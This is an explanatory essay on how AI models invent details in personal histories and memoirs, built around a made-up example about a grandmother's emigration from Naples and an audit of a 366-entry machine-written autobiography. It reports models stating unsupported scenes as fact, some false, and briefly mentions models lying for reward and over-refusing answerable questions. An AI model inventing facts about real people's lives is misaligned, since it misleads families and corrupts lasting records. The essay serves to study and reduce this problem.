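# How AI Models Invent Missing Details in Personal Histories, Family Records and Memoirs

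## What gap-filling confabulation is

Gap-filling confabulation occurs when an AI model completes an incomplete account of a person's life by inventing specific, plausible details and presenting them as known fact. People ask models for help with their own memoirs, family trees with stories attached, biographies, obituaries, and letters about friends or former employees. Some ask a model to speak as a relative who has died. The material they provide nearly always has gaps. A large language model, a program that learns from huge amounts of text to produce likely continuations, can still write a smooth page, often by adding names, weather, gestures and feelings that nobody supplied.

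### A page about a grandmother

Take an imaginary case. A user writes that her grandmother was Rosa Ferrante, born in 1921, that Rosa sailed from Naples, and that Rosa liked to tell how she traded her good shoes for an orange on the ship. The user asks for a page of family history. A realistic reply might begin:

> Rosa Ferrante was born in 1921. She was a teenager when war broke out in Europe. She sailed from Naples, which had long been one of Italy's major emigrant ports. On a grey morning in March 1948 she climbed the gangway with a cardboard suitcase while her mother, Assunta, wept on the quay. During the crossing she traded her good shoes for an orange. She ate it at the rail, one segment at a time, and kept the peel in her coat pocket because it smelled of home.

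| Sentence | Kind | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Born in 1921 | Supplied | The user's message |
| In her teens when war broke out | Inferred from the supplied facts | The birth year and the date of the war make her 17 or 18 |
| Naples as a great emigrant port | General historical background | True of the port, whoever sailed from it |
| March 1948, the suitcase, Assunta weeping | Invented | None |
| The shoes and the orange | Supplied | The user's message |
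| The rail, the segments, the peel | Invented | None |

The categories are less distinct in practice than in the table. Inferences vary in strength. Rosa's age in 1939 can be calculated, but calling her Italian would have been a guess, because ships from Naples after the war also carried refugees from other countries. Background turns into invention when a sentence attributes it to one person, as when the fact that many emigrants carried cardboard suitcases becomes "she climbed the gangway with a cardboard suitcase."

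*Argumentation-Based Person-Tailored Storytelling for Older Adults* (2026) reports that experts who reviewed machine-written stories for older adults saw general facts about a person turned into specific claims. One story turned an older woman's interest in watching sport into a competitive, boundary-pushing outlook that did not fit her.

The orange peel is probably the most troublesome addition because it builds on a true detail, and a granddaughter who recognises the orange has some reason to trust the sentence that follows it. The addition extends a supplied anecdote into a fuller scene, meaning a particular episode with a place, people and action. In *Auditing the Synthetic Memoir*, Renze (2026) describes the same mixture in a machine-written book about her own life, which placed real employers, cities and people in scenes that her records did not support.

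### Where the boundaries lie

The definition doesn't require the detail to be false. The name Assunta is *unsupported*, meaning that nothing the user said and no record the model consulted gives evidence for it. If a passenger list showed that Rosa sailed in 1951, "March 1948" would be *contradicted*. If an aunt confirmed that Rosa's mother was called Assunta, the model would have been right by chance, but the name would still have been a confabulation when the model wrote it.

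Philosophers take a similar view of human confabulation. Bortolotti (2017), in *Stranger than Fiction*, prefers to define it by missing evidence rather than by falsehood, since a person with no access to the evidence may still say something true by accident. *Confabulating, Misremembering, Relearning* also allows for "veridical confabulation", because the same process can produce a true or a false result.

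*Hallucination* is the general word for false or unsupported content that a model states as fact. It includes both gap-filling confabulation and ordinary wrong answers about public facts. *New sources of inaccuracy?* (Shao, 2025) gives the example of Google's AI Overview search summaries, which cited an April Fool's story about microscopic bees powering computers as fact. That error had a source, and anyone could trace and correct it. *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?* (de Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues, 2026) similarly describes a model that repeats an error from its training data as misinformed rather than confabulating. The Assunta example has no such source to trace.

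A lie is also different, because a liar believes that the statement is untrue. Models may produce strategic falsehoods too, and *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* distinguishes confabulation from cases in which a model "lies" in pursuit of a reward. But a model can fill in Rosa's departure without any such strategy, just by producing a plausible next sentence.

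The boundary between confabulation and fiction is harder to draw. If the user had asked for a short story loosely based on her grandmother, the orange peel would have been a good detail. In Bortolotti's account of human confabulation, a confabulated story has no better evidence behind it than a fairy tale, but the speaker offers it as a faithful report. The same sentence can therefore be fiction or confabulation, depending on what the user asked for and what the reader takes it to be. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), a survey of the field, acknowledges a grey zone in creative writing, where people may value output that they would reject elsewhere.

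A request such as "make it vivid" is ambiguous, because the user may want stronger verbs and better rhythm or may want new events. It seems a stretch to read it as permission to invent a name for somebody's great-grandmother.

### A word borrowed from the clinic

A common definition of confabulation is the production of false memories without intent to deceive. According to *Effectiveness of a neuropsychological treatment for confabulations after brain injury*, patients feel strongly that they are right, resist correction, and act on what they have said. The word comes from the Latin *fabula*, a story. According to *Substance abuse and susceptibility to false memory formation*, the psychiatrist Sergei Korsakoff first used it to describe patients with amnesia. In 1901 Karl Bonhoeffer distinguished dreamlike, spontaneous confabulation from a "confabulation of embarrassment", in which the patient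 covers a gap in memory, often with real memories moved to the wrong time.

Bortolotti describes a patient called Henry, whose frontal brain damage had impaired his memory. Henry correctly said that he was married with four children, but when asked how long he had been married, he said four months. He had been married for thirty years. When asked how he could have four children after four months of marriage, he said they were adopted, though they were his biological children. He was sincere both times, and his second answer was a reasonable way to reconcile the first with having four children.

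Human confabulation resembles what happened on Rosa's page. In both, there is a gap and a request that seems to require an answer, and the response is something coherent and plausible instead of "I don't know". De Boer and colleagues say this similarity is in observable behaviour and that the underlying mechanisms are fundamentally different. Human confabulation involves failures in judging where a memory came from, placing events in time, and checking what one recalls. A language model predicts the next piece of text from statistical patterns and has no memory of lived episodes.

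The analogy also fails because Henry was filling a gap in his own life, while the model is filling one in somebody else's, a difference that matters a good deal for family history. The model also may not show Henry's conviction. A chatbot that drops Assunta at the first objection is not behaving like a patient who defends his story.

Even the clinical subtypes of confabulation fit language models awkwardly. *The Character of Confabulation* adapts for language models a distinction that Kopelman drew in a 1987 study of patients. Spontaneous confabulation is confident and elaborate, while provoked confabulation consists of briefer wrong answers to direct questions. Rosa's page was prompted, as in provoked confabulation, but is as elaborate as the spontaneous kind.

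The main reason to still use "confabulation" is that "hallucination" is worse. Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, point out that a hallucination is a sensory experience without an outside stimulus, and language models have no sensory experiences. They admit that "confabulation" is less familiar and less evocative. Sui, Duede and colleagues (2024), in *Confabulation*, collect further reasons to prefer it: the word is more neutral towards people with mental disorders, it signals the absence of malice, and it also covers the way healthy people embellish their memories. de Boer and colleagues would keep "hallucination" for speech-recognition systems that insert words nobody spoke, because those systems have an audio signal to misinterpret.

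In *A Call to Address AI “Hallucinations”*, Hatem, Simmons and Thornton (2023) also worry about stigma, and propose the term "AI misinformation" instead. That term doesn't suit private lives well, because Shao defines misinformation as content that contradicts the best available evidence, and no evidence contradicts the detail about the orange peel.

Pantsar and Fabry (2024), in *How Not to Talk about Chatbot Mistakes*, reject all mental metaphors for those mistakes. They argue that a metaphor helps when it uses a well-understood subject to explain a less understood one, and that "confabulation" cannot do this because researchers still disagree about what it means in humans. Narrowing the term to false remembering creates another problem, because people who confabulate seem to remember something from their personal past, and chatbots have no personal past. They add that people confabulate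 partly to make sense of themselves, and they see no evidence that chatbots do this. They are also unpersuaded by "bullshit", the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech that is indifferent to truth, which other writers have applied to ChatGPT.

These are good objections to using the word to explain what happens inside a model. They are much weaker objections to using it to label a pattern in the text, which is all the definition above requires.

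Researchers, however, have given "confabulation" near-opposite meanings, which can confuse readers of the technical literature. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* defines a confabulation as a claim that is both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that it changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed, the number that sets a model's random choices between words. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) defines it as an incorrect output that persists whatever one changes when using the model. Suppose the user runs her request ten times. If the model names Rosa's mother as Assunta, then Carmela, then Lucia, the name looks like a confabulation in the first sense. If it gives Assunta every time, and Assunta is wrong, the name fits the second. The distinction makes little difference to the family, except that changing names are easier to catch.

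### Why private lives are hard to check

The facts are mostly absent from the training data. Shao notes that AI systems are more reliable on topics with plenty of good data and strong expert agreement. Rosa's crossing has neither. Perhaps a few people ever knew what happened on the ship, and none of them published it. A model may have been trained on enough text about Naples and emigrant ships to write a convincing scene, but that text contains no information about Rosa.

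Public records help only with the basic facts. A passenger list could settle the date and perhaps the name of a travelling companion, but no archive records the orange peel. Renze observes that personal archives are the only ground truth for a life, and that a scene missing from them may be real but unrecorded. A checker therefore cannot call the peel false, even though the user cannot show that it is true.

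That often leaves the user as the only judge, and an imperfect one, since she was not on the ship. The review *External and internal influences yield similar memory effects* (Otgaar, Mangiulli and colleagues, 2023) describes how people leave out things that happened and remember things that did not, even about their own lives. Psychologists call judging where a remembered detail came from *source monitoring*, and a detail in fluent prose about one's own grandmother offers few clues to its source.

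*I Recall the Past* (2025), a study of people who used image generators to recreate places they remembered, shows some of the difficulty. When one participant generated a picture of a *qilou*, a traditional arcaded building of southern China, the system added many shops, products and customers. One account in the study describes the resulting images as "somewhat different from my memories" and "more vivid". Participants selected among such additions, some of which ended up in the final images. They could at least compare the pictures with places they had seen, whereas Rosa's granddaughter has only the anecdote to check against.

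Families also keep what the AI writes. In *RemiHaven* (2025), a study of older people living away from their home towns, four participants strongly wanted an assistant to turn their memories into a life storybook for younger relatives who seldom visit those towns. One hoped it would put her stories together when she could no longer organise things herself. An error in such a book may outlast everyone who could have corrected it, so it can do harm for much longer than a wrong answer about a film's release date.

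### When invention is welcome

People want their life stories to be well written as well as accurate. *StorySage* (Talaei, Hippler and colleagues, 2025) presents an AI system that interviews people and drafts their autobiographies. One user said that it "wrote a better biography for me than I could do myself", but a few others felt that the drafts overstated the emotion of their memories, which some of them counted as a kind of inaccuracy. People who had tried an early prototype noticed hallucination in the text and missed their own voice in it. From conversations with these early users, the developers concluded that people who share their life stories expect the system to reflect them accurately. Designers therefore cannot treat the wish for good prose as permission to sacrifice accuracy.

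Some scholars also make a serious case for invention. Sui and colleagues (2024) defend confabulated text partly because it tends to be more story-like, and stories help people make sense of things. *Critical Confabulation* (Sui, Duede and colleagues, 2025) goes further. It starts from Saidiya Hartman's "critical fabulation", which is disciplined speculation about people whom archives left out, among them enslaved women whose accounts nobody preserved. Writing only what the record supports would leave them out again. Hartman's method ties each conjecture to the surviving evidence and does not present speculation as fact.

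To test whether models could help with this, Sui and colleagues built timelines for 156 little-known people from a collection of Black writing and thought, hid one event in each timeline, and asked models to supply it. They counted an answer as correct if an automatic measure scored its meaning as close enough to the hidden event. The best model, GPT-5-Chat, reached at most 59.7% accuracy. That is impressive for guesswork and useful to a historian looking for possibilities to investigate, but at least two in five guesses were wrong, even though the models could see the rest of the timeline.

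How much invention is acceptable depends on the task and on whether readers know about it. A memoirist may keep an imagined quayside if a bracket or note marks it as imagined. A bereaved person using a simulation of their grandmother may want it to chat freely, but still be upset to learn that it made up a story about the war. A genealogist can accept almost no invention, because once an invented date such as "March 1948" is copied into a family tree unmarked, the next researcher will search the wrong passenger lists.

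## Why models fill gaps in a life story

Rosa's granddaughter never gave a date for the sailing, so "March 1948" came from the model. Researchers attribute additions like this to what a model learns from text, what its developers reward, what makes it answer or decline, and what the user asked for. These explanations are mostly compatible because they involve different causes. Researchers disagree more about whether better models will stop adding such details.

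### Prediction from similar lives

A language model first learns to predict text, in a stage called *pretraining*. It assigns a probability to each possible continuation of a passage, and training raises the probabilities of the continuations that people wrote. The result is called a *base model*. In a second stage, *post-training*, developers use examples and rewards to turn the base model into an assistant.

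When a base model has to continue "Rosa Ferrante sailed from Naples in", its best prediction is a detail typical of people who left Naples by ship, such as a year of heavy emigration. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues ran Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku as a base model on the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", and it continued with "pickleball". The model had no information about Batkin, but a sentence that begins that way usually goes on to name a sport.

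A model that predicts words well can still make false statements. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) imagine a sentence about a woman who had a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday because of its reviews. A phone keyboard that suggests "sandwich" after "tuna" is predicting well. But a program that uses the same probabilities to write such sentences unprompted will mostly write false ones.

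The invented details also tend to be typical. An ordinary life is the most likely guess for a stranger, which may be why some generated biographies give everyone a spouse and two children. It is hard to notice that such details are invented because they are true of so many people.

### Facts seen once and facts never seen

Kalai and Vempala turned this observation into a theorem, and *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extended it to cover questions and "I don't know" answers. In the paper's main example, which is about birthdays, the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave "03-07" (3 July or 7 March), 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because Kalai was born in autumn.

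Einstein's birthday appears many times in the training text, while an ordinary person's may appear once, in an obituary. Alan Turing devised a way to estimate how much a sample has missed. The share of the sample made up of items seen exactly once is roughly the probability that the next item will be new. If 20% of the birthday statements in the training text appear only once, about 20% of birthday statements in the wider world concern people whose birthdays the training text left out.

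A model is *calibrated* when its probabilities match real frequencies. For example, when a calibrated forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain, it rains about 30% of the time. A calibrated model must assign about 20% of its probability to birthdays that were not in its training data. It has no way to distinguish the true ones, and only one of 365 possible dates is right for each person, so nearly all of that 20% goes to wrong dates. Kalai and colleagues therefore expect a base model to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts.

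In the 2025 version the bound holds with at least 99% probability and looks like this:

> error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here, s is the share of training examples whose question appears only once (with an answer other than "I don't know"), E is the number of wrong answers available for each question, N is the number of training examples, and δ measures miscalibration. With 100 million examples and 364 wrong dates per question, the terms containing E and N subtract about two percentage points. If s is 20%, the minimum error rate is therefore about 18%, less any miscalibration. With one million examples, those terms subtract about twelve points, which lowers the minimum to about 8%, again less any miscalibration.

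The proof assumes that the training text is entirely true, though errors in the text would only make the problem worse. It also assumes that the facts are *arbitrary*, meaning that they follow no pattern. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) gives the example of the publication date of *The Shining*, which a model has to learn through repetition. Arithmetic is different because a model can learn its rules.

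Calibration is the most important condition because a developer can give it up. A program that answers a fixed list of questions and says "I don't know" to everything else never hallucinates, but it isn't calibrated. Kalai and colleagues therefore say that hallucination is inevitable only for base models.

Experiments broadly support the theorem. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity* describes simulations by Miao and Kearns in which more novelty in the training set led to more hallucination. But in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025), Miao and Kearns found that the strength of this relationship varied a lot with the model and the data, so they drew only qualitative conclusions.

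The 20% figure is an average over all birthdays, including Einstein's, so it doesn't apply to the name of Rosa's mother, which never appeared in the training text. For such facts, Kalai and colleagues have a more general result, that a base model's error rate is at least roughly twice the rate at which it would misjudge whether a statement is valid. If a fact left no trace in the training text, the model can judge it little better than a coin toss would, so it misjudges close to 50% of the time and its error rate is close to 100%. It could still avoid an error with a lucky guess or by admitting ignorance. But Kalai and Vempala point out that a base model is unlikely to break off with "actually never mind, I have no idea" if its training text contains no such retractions. Family histories probably contain few.

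Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, drop the calibration condition and consider only whether a model ever produces statements outside its training text, which they call innovation. Under their assumptions, a model that innovates will almost certainly also hallucinate, and more training data alone won't prevent it. If the model spreads its probability over many unseen statements, most of those statements are false. If it concentrates its probability on one, it has no way to pick a true one.

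The proof doesn't apply directly to Rosa's page, because it treats all unseen statements as equally likely to be true. A mother is much more likely to have wept at a departure than to have juggled. The proof also leaves out the user's message, which mentioned the shoes and the orange. A model can repeat those details without error even though they weren't in the training text. Das and Srivastava suggest that feedback on a model's outputs could reduce hallucination while still allowing innovation.

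Kalai and Vempala also concede, more importantly for memoirs, that they see no clear statistical reason why a model must add facts to a source text it has been given, because a check against that text could filter them out. Every invented detail on Rosa's page would fail such a check. The theorem explains why a base model can produce a plausible quayside, but an assistant could still have left the gap unfilled.

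### Why guessing pays

Models may fill gaps rather than admit ignorance partly because of how developers score them. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks, the standard tests on which developers compete. Nine mark answers right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, grades responses to real users' requests on a scale, but an admission of ignorance may still score lower than a fair answer that contains hallucinations.

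Suppose a model's best guess at the name of Rosa's mother has a 30% chance of being right. If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns nothing, guessing earns 0.3 points on average, while omitting the name or asking the granddaughter for it earns 0. Even a guess with a 1% chance of being right would score higher on average than not guessing.

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t, and deducting t/(1−t) points for each wrong answer. If t is 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points, so a guess with a 30% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.3 − 0.7 × 9 = −6. If t is 0.5, a wrong answer loses 1 point and the same guess has an expected score of −0.4. The expected score is positive only when the chance of being right exceeds t, so the model does best by abstaining whenever its confidence is below t.

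A model is much less likely to guess a whole scene correctly than a name. If a scene contains five independent guesses, each with a 30% chance of being right, the chance that all five are right is 0.3⁵, or about one in 400 (0.24%), although each detail sounds reasonable on its own. If a grader gave one point for a wholly correct scene and nothing otherwise, inventing the scene would still have a higher expected score than asking the user a question.

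The details of a real event are connected, and a model that invents one may invent others to match. In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) checked successive claims in long answers from the Qwen3 family of open models. An unsupported claim was 1.08 to 1.71 times as likely after another unsupported claim as after a supported one, and the ratio rose with model size. A model treats the text it has already written as given, so after inventing a departure in March, it can go on to add a grey sky. Something similar may happen across a whole book, since Renze's audit found false premises that recurred between entries.

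This kind of dependence makes right answers cluster as well as wrong ones, so the 0.24% is probably too low. If each detail still has a 30% chance of being right overall, but depends on the one before it with Chakrabarti's highest ratio, the chance that the whole scene is correct rises to about 2.4%, which is still a very poor basis for a family record.

The incentive argument is persuasive, but Kalai and colleagues don't establish how much of the problem it explains. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that they name two causes, a model's inability to retrieve a fact and its reward for answering instead of abstaining, but don't measure their effects separately. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) provides some evidence that rewards matter. Moderate rewards for "I don't know" during training significantly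 reduced wrong answers without badly hurting performance, particularly in larger models.

A model that abstains too often is also a problem. A system that abstains on everything never hallucinates, as *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026) observes, so the useful measure is how much it can answer safely. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) cites a test in which Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct had the lowest hallucination rate on the questions it attempted, but wrongly refused 56.77% of the questions it could have answered. A memoir assistant that refused this often would infuriate its users.

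### When a familiar name switches off "I don't know"

Post-trained models do often decline to answer. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku the Batkin question in its normal assistant role, it replied with an apology that it could find no definitive record of him. They traced this reply through the model's *features*, which are patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognisable ideas, such as a sport or an unfamiliar name.

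Researchers found a group of "can't answer" features that seem to be active by default whenever the model acts as an assistant. Features for familiar people and topics suppress them. The model therefore answers "basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but declines to answer the same question about Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name. When they artificially strengthened the "known answer" features during the Batkin question, the model named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess.

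The mechanism can also fail without interference. When the researchers asked the model for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it named a famous paper by other people. When they asked for one by the less famous Josh Batson, one of the study's authors, it declined to name one. Karpathy's name had weakly activated some "known answer" features, which suppressed the refusal even though the model had no reliable information about his papers.

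Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had earlier found similar features in smaller open models, Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3.1. They tested the models on basketball players, films, cities and songs, counting an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and unknown if it got them all wrong. When they strengthened the "unknown" feature in the smallest Gemma model, it refused to answer almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities. Removing that feature's influence greatly reduced refusals.

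These experiments are good evidence that recognition affects refusal, because changing the features changed the answers. But the experiments don't give a complete account. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try. They also needed strong interventions, and strengthening the "unknown name" features did not make the model refuse the Jordan question.

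A model may also answer a question despite carrying an internal signal that it lacks the answer. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested ten open models on questions, some of which had a necessary document removed, similar to a family file with a missing page. The models' internal states distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions well above chance. Even so, the models leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions on average, with a range from 11% to 41%. Components in the earlier layers pushed towards an answer, and later components counteracted this too weakly. Nguyen and colleagues call this a failure of control rather than of knowledge.

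Rosa's name alone should be unfamiliar to a model. But her granddaughter also gave a birth year, a port and an anecdote, and those details might lead the model to treat Rosa as a familiar person, weakening its default "I don't know" as Karpathy's name did. Neither Lindsey and colleagues nor Ferrando and colleagues tested this hypothesis.

*Anchored Confabulation* (Lathkar, 2026) reports the closest test. Lathkar gave Claude Sonnet 160 questions that each required three linked facts, along with retrieved text and zero to three of those facts. The study measured how strongly a confident-sounding answer predicted that a better search system would have done better. A score of 0.5 means no relationship, and a higher score means the model sounded surer when its answer was worse. The score was 0.613 with no facts supplied, 0.656 with one, 0.595 with two and 0.536 with all three. Lathkar interprets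 this to mean that one confirmed fact commits the model to filling in the rest.

That pattern fits the hypothesis, but the rise is small, and it disappeared when Lathkar removed the retrieved text. Llama-3.1-8B also showed no rise after one fact. None of the questions concerned private lives, so the idea about Rosa is still a guess. It would be easy to test by giving a model the same gap surrounded by more and more true details.

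### The pull of the story

The memoir genre can also lead a model to invent details. Memoirs have scenes, and scenes usually include weather, gestures and named people. A model imitating the genre tends to include these details whether or not the user supplied them. This follows from next-word prediction, but there is little direct evidence for it.

Sui and colleagues provide some indirect evidence. They trained a classifier on Reddit posts to recognise stories, then applied it to three collections of chat replies that included hallucinations. In all three, the hallucinated replies scored higher on average, on a scale from 0 to 1.

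| Collection | Hallucinated replies | Truthful replies |
|---|---|---|
| FaithDial | 0.620 | 0.518 |
| BEGIN | 0.658 | 0.561 |
| HaluEval | 0.655 | 0.638 |

The gap is smallest in HaluEval, where ChatGPT wrote the hallucinated replies. People wrote the original replies in FaithDial, and BEGIN mixes human replies with those of older models such as GPT-2. The finding may therefore reflect human embellishment as much as the behavior of current AI. It also doesn't show that storytelling causes invention. Stories contain many details, which create more opportunities for error.

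The user's wish for a finished page probably adds to the pressure to invent details. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* cites research in which users consistently preferred full compliance to refusal. The granddaughter supplied enough facts for a few sentences. A reply with those sentences and some questions would be accurate, but she might well find it incomplete, and post-training that rewards what users like would push a model towards writing the full page.

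Instructions can also make models less likely to invent details. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) reports a 50-question test in which models were told to abstain when evidence was missing. Hallucination rates were 0% for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini and 6% for the older GPT-3.5-turbo, though the two GPT-4o models also declined 10% of the questions they could have answered. Even models that are now old could evidently hold back when told to. A user who asks for a vivid page about a grandmother is giving nearly the opposite instruction.

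### Whether better models invent less

The explanations make different predictions about progress.

| Explanation | What would reduce invention | Would a more capable model help with Rosa? |
|---|---|---|
| The fact is rare or absent in training | More exposure to the fact, or abstention | Not by knowing more, since nobody published the fact |
| Scoring rewards guesses | Credit for abstaining and penalties for errors | Only if developers also change what they reward |
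| Familiarity suppresses refusal | A better link between missing knowledge and refusal | Perhaps, unless supplied details also create false familiarity |
| The genre and the user call for a full scene | Clear permission to leave gaps | Probably not, and better prose may hide the additions |

Tests on software offer a useful comparison, because a made-up package name, like a made-up name for a great-grandmother, has the right form but matches nothing real. In *Refusing the Impossible* (2026), models in the smallest size group invented answers to requests for well-known impossibilities at a rate of 84%, compared with 32% in the largest group. Size helped much less when requests used plausible names for things that did not exist. Two models that shared a training recipe and differed mainly in size had the same overall rate of 46%.

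*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) reports that five models tested in 2026 invented package names at rates between 3.63% and 5.02%. The best model in a comparable 2024 study had a rate of 3.59%. The best result on this kind of error barely changed in two years, despite rapid progress elsewhere, although the rates were low to begin with.

Over a long text, a larger model can be much more accurate than a smaller one throughout and still lose accuracy faster. Chakrabarti argues that this faster decline makes bigger models less reliable. On one set of factual questions, the smallest Qwen3 model began with 63% of its claims unsupported, and that rate rose by about 14% in relative terms, which implies a final rate of about 72%. The largest model's rate began at 11% and rose by 153%, which implies about 28% by the end. A reader who checked only the larger model's opening paragraphs would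 therefore trust the rest too much, and a memoir chapter is long enough for this decline to matter.

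## An audit of 366 generated memoir entries

Checking a machine-written life story requires a long text, a well-documented subject and a lot of patience. Renze, the author and subject of an August 2026 study, believes she was the first to count how many scenes in a machine-written autobiography are supported by the subject's own records.

### The book and the records

The text was a gift book with one first-person entry for each day of a leap year. The entries averaged 543 words and totaled nearly 199,000. Each centered on a quotation, an anecdote from Renze's life and a lesson. She produced them in July and August 2025, mostly in ChatGPT. OpenAI's o3-pro designed a template, and GPT-4o, o3 and o4-mini-high wrote entries to fit it. She also ran a version of the prompt in Cursor, a programming tool. The logs don't show which model wrote which entry.

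According to those logs, the models received the template, two sample days that contained some personal facts, and the day's quotation, but not Renze's memoirs or archive. They may still have known more about her. One chat was titled "Bio-based Anecdote Generation", and Renze can't rule out that earlier messages supplied further details. The models could also have learned about her in training, because she has a public career under the name Heather Wilde. For example, a profile by the Women's Media Center describes her work at the software company Evernote from its very early days until it reached 100 million users.

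In July 2026, AI agents based on Anthropic's Claude checked the central scene of every entry against two memoirs, a ledger of anecdotes, 353,000 words of Renze's articles and talks, records she kept for a chatbot version of herself, a dated music catalogue and some web pages. They excluded the book and the ChatGPT logs because neither could independently confirm its own contents. The agents gave each scene one of four verdicts.

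| Verdict | Definition in the rubric | Entries | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified | "specific scene corroborated" | 12 | 3.3% |
| Weak | "real setting/person, invented specific scene" | 227 | 62.0% |
| Unverified | "no anchor; generic invention" | 108 | 29.5% |
| Contradicted | "asserts something FALSE about her life" | 19 | 5.2% |

On this scale, the claim that Rosa traded her shoes for an orange would be rated "verified" if her granddaughter's account counted as a record. The claim that Rosa's mother wept on the quay at Naples would be rated "weak", because Rosa did sail from Naples but nothing supports the scene.

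### Unconfirmed scenes and false ones

Renze's main result is that 354 of the 366 entries (96.7%) failed verification, meaning they received a verdict other than "verified". The records disproved only 19 entries (5.2%). The other 335 failures (91.5% of the book) were unsupported, so the records alone are compatible with any share of false entries between 5.2% and 96.7%.

The entry for 1 May, for example, has Renze juggling work for three stakeholders at Evernote and crying at 2 a.m. She did work there, and few people record every bad night, so the scene could have happened even though no source supports it. An entry about an RV trip to Disney "with the kids" can't be accurate, because she has no children. A fuller archive would move some unsupported scenes into the verified or contradicted class, so the 96.7% could fall and the 5.2% could rise even if the book stayed the same.

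Even so, most of the 335 scenes are probably false, because a model without the facts can be right only by luck. Renze instead argues that 19 provable errors make it unsafe to assume the remaining scenes are accurate. This warning is fair but doesn't help much in estimating how many are wrong.

Renze could have narrowed the range a lot, but she gave written rulings on only four points. Those rulings overrode any other verdict. In one of them, she confirmed that a claim about her education was true, though the auditors had listed it among the book's recurring falsehoods.

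Renze recommends a similar procedure for repairing such a book. An editor checks documented facts against sources and asks the subject to confirm or deny important personal facts in writing. The editor then collects confirmed anecdotes from the archive and rewrites the failed entries, keeping the reflection and dropping the scene. She has not yet tested how readers respond to the result.

### What survived and what kept coming back

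The 12 verified scenes came mostly from Renze's public career or from stories she had told in public for years. Several concern Evernote, which she joined as employee number eight. Others include a win on *College Jeopardy*, a move from a house to a sailboat, and an interview at Kodak in which someone asked her how many gas stations the United States had.

A model is very unlikely to have guessed the Kodak question, which presumably came from Renze's published writing, the sample days or something she had typed earlier. So the models probably had at least some true anecdotes to work with, though readers can't tell from the study how many. The verified scenes are therefore poor evidence of what a model would produce for someone with no public record.

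The auditors also listed nine false premises that recurred across the book, and keyword searches linked them to 31 entries. The premises included children who did not exist, a past as an ocean sailor, a car crash in adulthood, and a first keynote speech in Antarctica. Some distort real events. Renze had lived on a sailboat in Mexico, but one entry describes her preparing to sail to New Zealand. She had survived a near-fatal car accident as a teenager, but other entries describe her as an adult in a hospital bed, unsure whether she would walk again. These distortions resemble the displaced memories in Bonhoeffer's "confabulation of embarrassment".

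The keyword counts are upper limits. The five hits for the invented adult crash include the verified entry about the teenage accident, and the four hits for ocean sailing include the verified entry about moving to a sailboat.

Renze compares the repeated falsehoods to attractors, states that a system keeps returning to. A simpler explanation may be that a model wrote many entries in one conversation, so the clustering of unsupported claims that Chakrabarti found within long answers extended across days. Nobody can check this, because the files don't record the order in which the models wrote the entries. The RV trip with the kids appears on 8 August and again on 29 August, and by the second mention it seems to a reader like an established part of her life.

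### How well the raters agreed

Because AI agents had assigned the original verdicts, Renze had two AI raters from a different model family repeat part of the work. Each rated a random sample of 60 entries. Rater B had seen some of the original results, including the overall counts, while rater C had seen none. Rater B agreed with the original audit about whether a scene was verified on 57 entries (95.0%), and rater C agreed on 59 (98.3%).

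These figures show that the raters agree that almost everything fails, but not whether any of them can reliably recognise a true scene. Rater C verified no scenes, so a rater who failed all 60 entries without reading them would also have scored 98.3%. Across the two samples, the original auditors had verified four scenes, and the new raters confirmed only one of them.

*Cohen's kappa* is a common way to correct for agreement by chance:

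> κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Chance agreement depends on how often each rater uses each label. On the four verdicts, rater B matched the original audit on 38 of 60 entries, or 63.3%. Chance alone would have produced about 40.2%, so kappa is (0.633 − 0.402)/(1 − 0.402), or 0.387. Rater C matched 81.7% of the verdicts, for a kappa of 0.573. These values are conventionally called "fair" and "moderate".

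Renze doesn't report kappa for the simpler question of whether a scene was verified, because kappa can be low despite high agreement when nearly every item belongs to one class. Her published counts imply values of 0.375 for rater B and 0 for rater C. In *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017) describe three people who classified 57 clinical trials and agreed 84.2% of the time on one feature, yet had a kappa of only 0.042. They recommend AC1 instead, which on Renze's counts would be about 0.95 for rater B and 0.98 for rater C. But AC1 would also give a high score to a rater who failed every scene, and four verified scenes are too few to test whether raters can recognize one, whichever statistic is used.

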